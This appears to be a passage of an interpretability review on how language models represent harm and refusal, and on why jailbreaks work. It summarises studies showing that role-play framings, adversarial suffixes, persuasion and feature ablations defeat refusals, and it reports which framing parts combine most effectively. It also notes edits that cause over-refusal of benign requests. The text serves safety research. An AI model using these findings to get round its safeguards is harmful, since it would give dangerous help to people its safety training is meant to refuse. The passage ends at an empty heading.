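Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last template token before the reply in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions. But when they left out the template tokens after the request, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3, and by about 15 and 17 points in the other two models. Part of the refusal signal therefore seems to form only at the template tokens, although a prompt without them also departs from the format the models were trained on.

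Harm and refusal normally occur together, so the researchers looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They scored each internal state h by

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where μ₁ is the mean state on refused harmful requests, μ₀ is the mean on accepted harmless ones, and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly scored positive and refused harmless ones negative, so the states there group by harm. At the last template token the scores reversed, and the states group by whether the model refuses.

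The position in the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the position in the template gives a refusal direction. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, yet adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of requests and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, though the harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models. We can't use ordinary requests to see how the directions differ, because both lead to the same reply.

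The researchers therefore designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a request look harmful should produce "Certainly", while one that only triggers refusal should produce "No". The table shows the typical result for harmless requests.

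| Direction added | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | an answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness | often a refusal | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | a refusal | "No" |

The bottom row is weak evidence on its own, since the model would have answered "No" anyway. Subtracting the refusal direction is more informative, because this tended to make the model answer "Certainly" about a harmless request. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The refusal direction seems instead to push the model towards or away from negative replies, whatever the question is. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No", as we would expect if that direction represents harm.

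The researchers added the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction at every token because it had little effect otherwise. This could explain part of the difference in results. Still, the refusal direction did not change the model's judgement of harm, even though it was added at more tokens.

### Which framings change the reading of harm

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the score at the last request token over all layers and marks a prompt as harmful if the average is positive. They tested it on attack prompts that each model had failed to refuse. The table shows how many of them it still marked as harmful.

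| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Ready-made template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Adversarial suffixes almost always removed the refusal but left the harm signal in place, which agrees with the earlier finding by Zou and colleagues. Persuasion, which rephrases the request and often adds a claimed purpose, changed the harm signal in a quarter to more than half of the successful cases. The templates, which place the request in a prepared scene or persona, left the harm signal in place in both Llama models but removed it in almost half the cases in Qwen2. The same type of framing can therefore work differently on different models.

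A low harm score doesn't always mean that the model has misjudged the request. Persuasive rewording can turn a request for an attack plan into a somewhat different request, for a discussion that stresses prevention. The score also depends on the 200 examples the researchers used to build the detector. On a set of harmful texts from OpenAI's content moderation work, the Qwen2 detector recognised only 20 to 51 per cent, depending on the category. With a few dozen examples from the same set, it recognised 83 per cent or more. Some persuasive prompts may therefore score as harmless because they don't resemble the detector's examples.

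The harm signal also varied more between types of risk than the refusal signal did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other risks, while the equivalent average for refusal directions was 0.89. This fits the idea that many kinds of harm feed into a common refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

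Later work supports the separation in other settings. *HARC* (2026) reports that three attacks each changed the two signals differently. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier trained to recognise harm from the internal states at the reply positions gave a median score of 0.998 when the model went on to comply with a harmful request, and 0.008 when it went on to refuse a harmless one. A classifier that only detected refusals would have shown the opposite pattern. However, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.9, so refusal probably contributes to the signal in some cases.

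### Matched requests inside role-play

Persuasion, templates and suffixes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which part of a prompt matters. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a more controlled study of role-play. They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They then placed both versions in four role-play framings, based on academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. Each framing had a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer.

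The researchers ran these prompts on four open models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over the four framings.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
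| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates ranged from 41.0 to 99.4 per cent without the framing and from 0 to 10.4 per cent with it. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made almost no difference; it still refused at most 0.5 per cent of the framed requests.

Gemma's refusal rates for plain requests are probably too low. The figures for three of the models, including Gemma, come from a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals. In a separate run on 257 AdvBench requests, where language models judged the replies, Gemma refused 98.8 per cent of the plain versions. The program may therefore have missed many refusals. This could also affect the internal measurements, because the researchers used the program's labels to group the requests.

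They kept only requests that the model refused when plainly worded, and divided these by whether the model still refused them under role-play. The group it still refused was small, with 0 to 89 requests for each combination of model and framing, and was empty for Qwen3.

### A ratio for comparing internal contrasts

For each group, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how strongly the internal states distinguished harmful requests from their benign counterparts. Let r be the mean state on the plain harmful requests minus the mean on the plain benign ones, and let δ be the same difference when both versions are inside the role-play. The projection ratio is

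ρ = (δ · r) / (‖r‖² + ε)

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means that the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction.

Suppose the plain harmful requests have a mean state of (6, 1) and the plain benign ones (2, 1), so that r = (4, 0). Role-play changes these means to (6, 5) and (3, 4). Both have moved a long way in the second coordinate because both now contain a persona and a scene, but subtraction removes most of this common shift and leaves δ = (3, 1). Ignoring ε, the ratio is

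ρ = (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75

At the assistant-start tokens, suppose r is again (4, 0) but δ is only (0.4, 0.8). The ratio is then 1.6 / 16 = 0.1. It has fallen because the contrast has shrunk to 22 per cent of its original length and now points in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.45 to r. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.45 gives about 0.1 again.

The measured values were close to these invented ones. The table lists the ratios on AdvBench, averaged over the framings and the last quarter of the layers.

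| Model | Request, refusal removed | Request, refusal kept | Assistant-start, refusal removed | Assistant-start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

At the request, the contrast survived role-play about equally well whether or not the model then refused. At the assistant-start tokens, it was weak in both groups but two to three times as strong where the refusal survived. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. Again leaving out Qwen3, the ratios at the assistant-start tokens were 0.17 to 0.25 where role-play removed the refusal and 0.35 to 0.40 where it did not. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, a name that suggests a signal weakening between the request and the reply, but they state that they have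 not identified a mechanism that carries such a signal.

The difference between the groups came mostly from the size of the contrast. In all 20 comparisons that the data allowed, the contrast had shrunk more where the refusal disappeared than where it survived, while its direction had changed more in only 13. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers measured both against a common r, and when they excluded framings with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals.

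### How persona, scenario and instructions combine

Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions on the same request to find out which parts of the role-play mattered. The table gives averages for three models, excluding Qwen3, over both benchmarks and all four framings.

| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
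| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The scenario alone raised harmful compliance by only 5.4 points, and the closing instructions alone by only 12.5. If these effects simply added up, using both would bring compliance to 31.8 per cent, but it reached 65.8 per cent. Across all four models, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 35.0 points. When a persona was already present, the combined effect was instead 9.2 points smaller than the sum, perhaps because compliance was already so high that it had less room to rise.

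The model refused at almost the same rate when the prompt combined a persona with a scenario as when it combined a scenario with closing instructions, but the rate of harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the second combination. The closing instructions apparently work partly by turning vague or harmless non-refusals into harmful answers.

The size of these effects depends on how the replies were labelled. The automated judges marked about 16 per cent of their verdicts as uncertain. Even if all of these, and all the replies judged neither refusals nor harmful, were mislabelled in the least favourable way, adding either the scenario or the closing instructions to a prompt that already had the other would still increase compliance, but the excess could disappear.

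A threshold would produce this kind of interaction, as in the invented example where reduced drive and added suppression switched off a safety feature only in combination. Two reductions in drive could do the same, and so could two sources of suppression. The eight combinations show that the parts depend on one another, but not which of these mechanisms is at work inside the model.

### Editing the states where the answer begins

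The ratios show only that the contrast at the assistant-start tokens is weaker when the refusal disappears. To test whether the states at those tokens influence refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them without changing the prompt. They added the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, to the states of harmful requests in role-play. In the worked example, this would be (4, 0) − (0.4, 0.8) = (3.6, −0.8).

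In the most effective settings, this edit raised refusal to 100 per cent in Llama for every framing on both benchmarks. It was less reliable elsewhere. In Qwen3, it raised refusal of AdvBench requests by 99.2 percentage points under the security exercise framing but by only 0.2 under the military one. The researchers also tried the opposite, weakening the component along r in plainly worded requests. In the most effective setting for one model, it stopped refusing 96.8 per cent of the requests it had previously refused.

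These figures are upper limits because the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to compute r and δ, and reported the best result from many layers and strengths. The most effective repairs added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, which could cause a refusal regardless of what the role-play had changed.

In a second experiment, the researchers computed the edit on one set of requests and tested it on another. They shifted the states towards their average for prompts without the scenario, but left the scenario and the closing instructions in the prompt. The table gives the changes in percentage points on 258 pairs of AdvBench requests, averaged over two layers and two framings.

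| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The models whose refusals of harmful requests increased most also refused benign requests most often. The edit made Gemma refuse nearly everything. The edit therefore does more than undo the effect of the scenario, because an edit that did only that would leave the benign requests alone.

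The average for Llama combines very different results from two layers. At one layer, the edit reduced harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised refusal of benign requests by about one point. At the other, it almost eliminated harmful compliance but raised refusal of benign requests by 65 to 67 points. So some of the scenario's effect can be reversed without much over-refusal, at least in this model. Similar edits for the closing instructions reduced harmful compliance by 11 to 35 points. When the prompt also contained a persona, many of the effects were close to zero.

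### Heads and feed-forward blocks in one Llama model

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components that produce these effects in Llama-3.1 8B, using AdvBench requests in the security exercise. They recorded each component's output at the assistant-start tokens on a prompt without the scenario. They then ran the same request with the scenario, replacing the output of one component or a small group with the recorded output. If the model refuses after the substitution, that component or group's response to the scenario helped prevent the refusal.

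Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer together had the largest effect. It reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points on the 258 test requests (95 per cent interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. For the closing instructions, replacing a feed-forward block had the largest effect, reducing harmful compliance by 33.3 points, while replacing three heads in a different layer reduced it by 29.5. Replacing random groups of heads had no comparable effect, except for one group that included a selected head and reduced compliance by 37.2 points.

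Replacing the entire attention output of the layer that contains the three scenario heads reduced compliance by only 37.2 points, less than replacing those three heads alone. The scenario must also change other heads in that layer in ways that favour refusal, and replacing them undoes those changes. During the search, replacing certain other components raised harmful compliance by as much as 30 points. The scenario evidently changes many components, some in ways that favour refusal and others in ways that reduce it, and the fall in refusal is the net effect.

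The reverse substitution had a much weaker effect. When the researchers inserted the three heads' outputs from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it, harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points. The same test on the three heads for the closing instructions raised it by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The heads therefore contribute to the effect of a framing already in the prompt, but they can't reproduce much of it by themselves.

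It is unclear what the scenario heads respond to. The researchers suspected that they distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. On 32 requests, the model refused every time when the prompt told it to carry out the activity, and gave harmful answers to 53 to 81 per cent when the prompt asked for an analysis. Transferring the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt to the second reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 percentage points. But transfers between different wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25 in another. The heads are therefore sensitive to wording in some way that doesn't match this distinction.

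The researchers also tested whether the feed-forward block for the closing instructions works through the three later heads. Replacing both the block and the heads reduced harmful compliance by 53.1 percentage points on 32 requests, compared with 40.6 for the block alone. But the block's effect was just as large when they held the heads at their original outputs, so they found no sign that the block works through the heads.

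### Other explanations for the weaker contrast

The difference between the harmful and benign group means can shrink even if each harmful request still differs strongly from its benign counterpart. Suppose that role-play leaves one harmful request differing from its counterpart by (0.4, 2) and another by (0.4, −2). The mean difference is (0.4, 0), about a fifth as long as either. The model could still distinguish each harmful request from its counterpart, even though the average difference is small. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise caution that their measure doesn't show how much information about harm can still be recovered.

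The contrast could also shrink because the benign request's value rises. Suppose a plain harmful request has a value of 6 along r and its benign counterpart has a value of 2. Role-play could change these to 2.4 and 2, or to 6 and 5.6. The contrast is 0.4 either way, but in the second case only the benign value has changed. This is plausible because the framings themselves mention attacks. With the scenario and closing instructions present, the automated judge found harmful content in 32 to 43 per cent of the replies to benign requests. The researchers can't tell whether the replies had become harmful or the judge had misread them. However, in the complete role-play, the three models with reported figures refused at most 2.2 per cent of the benign requests. If the benign values had risen and the signal still led to refusal, this figure should have been much higher.

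Nobody has independently checked the benign counterparts. At least one is still harmful and another is garbled, but excluding both barely changes the results of the edits. Most of the models also received a short system message with the plain requests and none with the role-play, so the first comparison changed both the framing and the system message. The system message can't explain the main effect on refusal, because the test of the eight combinations treated every version alike and refusal still fell from 78.0 to 4.4 per cent. Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages, showed the same pattern of ratios, but the system message's influence on the ratios in Llama and the two Qwen models is unknown.

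Some of the difference between the two positions follows from how these models work. A token's state can depend only on the tokens before it, so instructions that come after the request cannot change the states at the request. The contrast there would be the same even if those instructions made the model reinterpret the whole request. Only the persona and the part of the scenario that precedes the request could have weakened the contrast.

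Even if the signal for harmful requests did fall at the assistant-start tokens, inhibition might not be the cause. The heads at these tokens might attend less to the request, as they did with the adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B. The features that produce the refusal signal might receive weaker input, or other features might suppress them. All three would lower the same ratio, and adding the missing contrast could restore refusal in each case.

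*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that an attack which supplies the first words of the model's reply can stop refusals without mainly suppressing a safety mechanism. In models from three families, refusal collapsed under this attack, but a simple classifier trained on internal states still detected harm, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Blocking the early reply's attention to the supplied words greatly reduced the harmful content, as one would expect if those words had been suppressing a safety mechanism. But the same intervention also lowered the share of harmful content in a base model without safety training, from 64 to 25 per cent. Blocking a comparable amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64 per cent. The base model had no trained refusal to suppress, so the supplied words must have worked mainly by giving it a text to continue. In the safety-trained models, only a small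 additional effect was specific to safety.

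## Individual features that refusal depends on

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks each perform many functions, so tracing a framing's effect to a few of them doesn't reveal what they compute. Sparse dictionaries provide smaller units, called features. Researchers have used them to find the features that refusal depends on, with counts ranging from one to more than two thousand. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they remove features and what they count as a refusal.

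### How feature ablation works

Most of these studies use sparse autoencoders, which approximate a residual-stream state h as a weighted sum of decoder vectors. Leaving out a constant term,

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + ε

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and ε is the error, the part of the state that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training typically lowers a quantity such as

‖ε‖² + λ · (number of active features)

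where a larger λ gives descriptions with fewer features but larger errors.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects what counts as one feature. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3 chat models. For the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably. They suggest this may be because a larger dictionary splits stable features into finer, less consistent ones. The number of features that refusal seems to need therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

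To ablate a set S of features, a researcher subtracts what they contribute and lets the model continue from the new state:

h̃ = h − Σ aᵢdᵢ (summed over the features in S)

The error ε stays in place, so the dictionary's inaccuracy does not itself alter the reply.

Ablating a feature is more selective than removing a direction. For example, two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations of 3 and 2 together give the state (4.2, 1.6). Ablating the first feature leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is the second feature's full contribution. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1.6), which also deletes part of the second feature's contribution. It can therefore take many feature ablations to match the effect of removing one direction.

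### Large feature sets and dormant features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features whose ablation makes Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B comply with harmful prompts. They first collected the features in each layer whose decoder vectors were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. For each prompt, they enlarged this pool until ablating all of it produced a harmful answer or they reached a limit.

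They then pruned the pool by ablating the candidates, restoring small random blocks of features, and measuring the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal in these models. They kept only the blocks that changed this probability enough when restored.

In the last stage, they looked for related features with a factorisation machine, a statistical model that takes pairs of inputs into account. Its prediction from the feature activations x is

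ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of features. A pair contributes only when both its features are active, and the learned vectors vᵢ and vⱼ determine how much. The researchers trained this model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, then added features whose vectors resembled those of the features they already had.

The table gives the results on 861 harmful prompts. The percentages are shares of prompts that produced a successful attack.

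| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.5% | 8% |
| After ablating the pruned sets | 33% | 70% |
| Distinct features in the pruned sets | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, inactive on the prompts | 1,656 | 77 |
| After ablating only the active ones | 12% | 43% |
| Distinct features after the last stage | 2,702 | 556 |
| After ablating the enlarged sets | 31% | 57% |

The feature sets matter to refusal. When the researchers ablated equally many randomly chosen active features, they obtained no successes in Llama and five in Gemma. The table's totals count every feature that appeared in any prompt's set, so they do not show how many features a single refusal needs. The gap between Gemma's 2,538 features and Llama's 110 also results partly from the search method. Llama's replies degenerated almost as soon as the pool grew, so its pool stayed small, while the researchers allowed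 up to 20 times as many candidates per layer in Gemma.

It is unclear what most of these features represent. According to automatically generated descriptions, some concern harm and violence, but most concern programming constructs and punctuation. Three people read the descriptions and sample texts for a selection of Llama's features and assigned the features to categories of harm. Only 13 per cent of their choices matched the categories of prompt on which the features were active. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.

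Surprisingly, the ablation worked better when it included inactive features, even though these contribute nothing to the state. When the researchers left them out, success fell from 70 to 43 per cent in Llama and from 33 to 12 per cent in Gemma. They concluded that ablating the active features switches on inactive ones, which then keep the refusal going. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

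Two features are enough to produce the effect. Suppose A and B both push the model towards refusal, but A, in an earlier layer, also suppresses B. Ablating B alone changes nothing, because B is already inactive. If only A is ablated, B becomes active and the model still refuses. The refusal disappears only when both are ablated. Prakash and colleagues did not establish whether their dormant features become active for this reason.

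In Llama, 74 per cent of the dormant features became active after the researchers ablated the active ones, but about 97 per cent of these did so at the special token that opens every prompt. This token comes before the request, and its state contains no information about it, so features that become active there cannot be detecting the request's harm again. They could still support refusal in some general way. The researchers tested this in both models by forcing dormant features on at the opening token during harmless requests. Gemma called meditation potentially harmful at lower strengths and refused to discuss it at higher ones. Llama produced only garbled sentences containing the word "no". The evidence for dormant refusal features is therefore stronger in Gemma, where they also became active at a wider range of tokens.

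The features added in the last stage behaved differently in the two models. In Llama, ablating them alone produced harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off an average of 12 per cent of the earlier set's active features and reduced the activation of the rest by 81 per cent. This looks more like one group feeding the other than like two groups that can replace each other. In Gemma, ablating the added features alone produced harmful answers to only eight prompts.

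Prakash and colleagues also argue that refusal features interact non-linearly. When they chose Llama's features with a linear classifier instead of the factorisation machine, ablation succeeded on only 101 prompts. But the factorisation machine had an advantage unrelated to interactions, because the researchers used it to find features similar to ones they already knew mattered, while they ranked the classifier's features only by weight. The dormant features are better evidence of non-linearity.

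### Harm features that feed refusal features

Many of the same researchers found far smaller sets of features in the same two models in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). They also began with features aligned with the refusal direction, then ranked them by their estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Twenty features per prompt were enough to produce many harmful answers. They excluded the opening token, where most of Llama's dormant features had appeared, because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative.

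The smaller number is consistent with the larger one because Yeo and colleagues reversed the features instead of deleting them. They multiplied each activation by a negative number, so each feature pushed in the opposite direction from usual. In the earlier example of ten features that each contribute 0.5 to the refusal direction, deleting five leaves half the signal, but reversing five gives 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. Half of the features appear to control the whole refusal, even though the other half still work normally.

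To find out what the features do, Yeo and colleagues identified a set for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every set. Reversing these common features produced many more harmful answers than reversing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. The researchers therefore called the common ones refusal features and the specific ones harm features. These names are less certain than they sound, because they are based on how widely a feature recurs and what happens when it is reversed.

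They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. Reversing the harm features lowered the refusal features' activation at the template tokens by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Reversing random sets with 100 times as many features lowered it by only 5 and 19 per cent. Reversing the harm features also lowered the probability of the word "I", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

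This result is consistent with harm features activating refusal features, but the way the features were selected may exaggerate the effect. All the candidates had decoder vectors close to the refusal direction. Reversing any of them subtracts from that direction, which could lower the activation of refusal features regardless of what the reversed feature normally represents. The random features did not share this alignment, so comparing the candidates with them doesn't rule this out.

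Yeo and colleagues also examined harmful requests reworded to look harmless. About 70 per cent of these succeeded against each model. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them back into openly harmful requests, and kept those that the models then refused. The table shows how much less the features activated on the disguised versions than on the open ones.

| Model | Features | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
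|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successfully disguising a harmful request left the harm features nearly unchanged but weakened the refusal features. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for several attacks, using directions instead of features. In Gemma, both groups weakened, the harm features mostly at the final template tokens. The same kind of rewording therefore seems to affect an earlier step in Gemma than in Llama.

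The researchers describe these changes as suppression, but they measured only a fall in activation, which weaker drive would also produce.

Their test of added text has the same limitation, although it controls the wording better. They left the harmful request unchanged and appended a phrase with framing words, such as ones that call the text fictional or satirical. On average, this lowered the activation of the refusal features by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the fall occurred at the word for fiction. With that word present, reversing the harm features lowered the refusal features by much less than before. The word may interrupt the route from the harm features to refusal, or the refusal features may already have been too low to fall much further. A fall in activation also does not necessarily end a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that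 single words suggesting fiction had no reliable effect on refusal rates.

The refusal features helped predict how a model would respond to unfamiliar prompts. Yeo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new plain requests and on disguised ones that the model had answered. Some classifiers used the model's whole internal state, and others used only the refusal features. The researchers counted "harmless" as the correct label for a disguised request because the model had not refused it.

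| Model | Classifier reads | Correct on plain requests | Correct on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Whole state | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Whole state | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The refusal features are better at predicting whether the model will answer a disguised harmful request, but worse at detecting harm. The classifier that scored 3 per cent had correctly labelled 97 per cent of the disguised requests harmful. Llama's internal state therefore still resembled its state on openly harmful requests, even though the model answered.

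### A feature that writes the first word

The clearest case of a single decisive feature comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which covers a different kind of refusal, where the model declined harmless factual questions when it lacked the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ends, and nearly all of them opened by mentioning that cutoff.

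Kazei found one feature that was active on every refusal and whose decoder vector raised the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal. He then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added this vector to the model's state just before the reply. When the added vector was strong enough, a refusal opening became the most probable first word in all 30 cases.

However, only about a third of the resulting replies were refusals. The rest began like refusals but then answered the request. Forcing the model to start with the same opening word, without changing its internal state, led to refusals about as often, so the feature seems to affect the reply only through that word. The word alone doesn't reliably make the model refuse, at least when it would otherwise have answered.

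Activity alone is poor evidence that refusal depends on a feature. In the same study, a feature associated with apologies was active on 97 per cent of the refusals, but adding its vector never made the model begin with an apology. Two other directions, one from a classifier and one found by optimisation, had much the same effect as the decisive feature's vector, although the three were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the model's state the opposite way along any of them turned most refusals into attempts at an answer, and most of these attempts were wrong.

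Kazei notes that nobody has tested whether this direction is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests, so his result can't settle whether one feature carries safety refusals. But it is a reason for caution about studies that identify refusals by typical phrases. He et al. report that selected features can steer Qwen3 models towards refusal, but they count any reply that contains a stock refusal phrase. A reply that starts with such a phrase and then answers the question would still count as a refusal.

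### Tracing connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ablating a feature can show that a refusal depends on it, but not what activates it. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace what activates a feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

The researchers first trained a transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, they then built a replacement model that uses these features in place of the feed-forward blocks, copies the attention patterns from the original run, and includes error nodes for everything the features fail to reproduce.

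With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on the input of another is a simple product. In the simplest case, where both are at the same token position, an active feature s adds

w(s → t) = aₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

to the input of feature t. If s has an activation of 4 and dₛ · eₜ is −0.5, it contributes −2 and is a suppressor of t. A positive product would be part of the drive. An attribution graph has the active features as its nodes and these products as its connections. Researchers trace it backwards from a word of the reply and discard the parts that contribute little.

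The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests what the original model does. The researchers tested the main claims they drew from it by changing features in Claude itself. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are ones where it worked.

One example is a request to advertise cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Claude writes an advertisement for either product alone but refuses to write one for both, so the refusal depends on the combination. Because Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", the researchers traced the graph back from that word.

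A search for connections that hold across prompts started from a general "harmful request" feature and found that many of the features feeding it represent particular dangers, such as hidden access to a computer system. These specific features respond mainly to ordinary text. General harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user addresses an assistant, and they feed refusal features deeper in the model.

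To see whether the same features recur, Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. Their decoder vectors formed loose clusters with different meanings, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector. This is compatible with the large shared component that Joad and colleagues found across 11 kinds of refusal. The count of several dozen is based on influence in the graphs, not on ablating each feature in turn.

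Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features that trigger refusal. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction present before chat training. Part of the evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is indirect, because pretraining text contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses, so a dictionary trained on it could lack refusal features even if the model has them.

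### A default refusal that other features hold down

The study's clearest inhibitory circuit concerns questions the model can't answer. When asked which sport an unknown person plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of him, but it answered correctly when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

In the graph for the unknown name, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress the group, and the model answers.

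The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about the unknown person, Claude named a sport seemingly at random. When they inhibited these features on the question about Jordan, its answers sometimes suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

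The circuit may also explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name even though it had not learned which papers he wrote. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

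The "known answer" circuit controls refusals due to missing knowledge, which differ from refusals of harmful requests. The drive to refuse for missing knowledge is present in nearly every conversation, so the outcome depends on whether something suppresses it. In the harm circuit, the request itself drives refusal by activating features for particular dangers. The "known answer" circuit shows that other features can suppress a refusal in a chat model, but it doesn't show that a fictional scene or a claimed purpose suppresses safety refusals in this way.

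Even when models lack the knowledge to answer, their default behaviour varies. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default to Claude's and attempts an answer unless something marks the question as one to decline. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly.

### A coded request that the model understood too late

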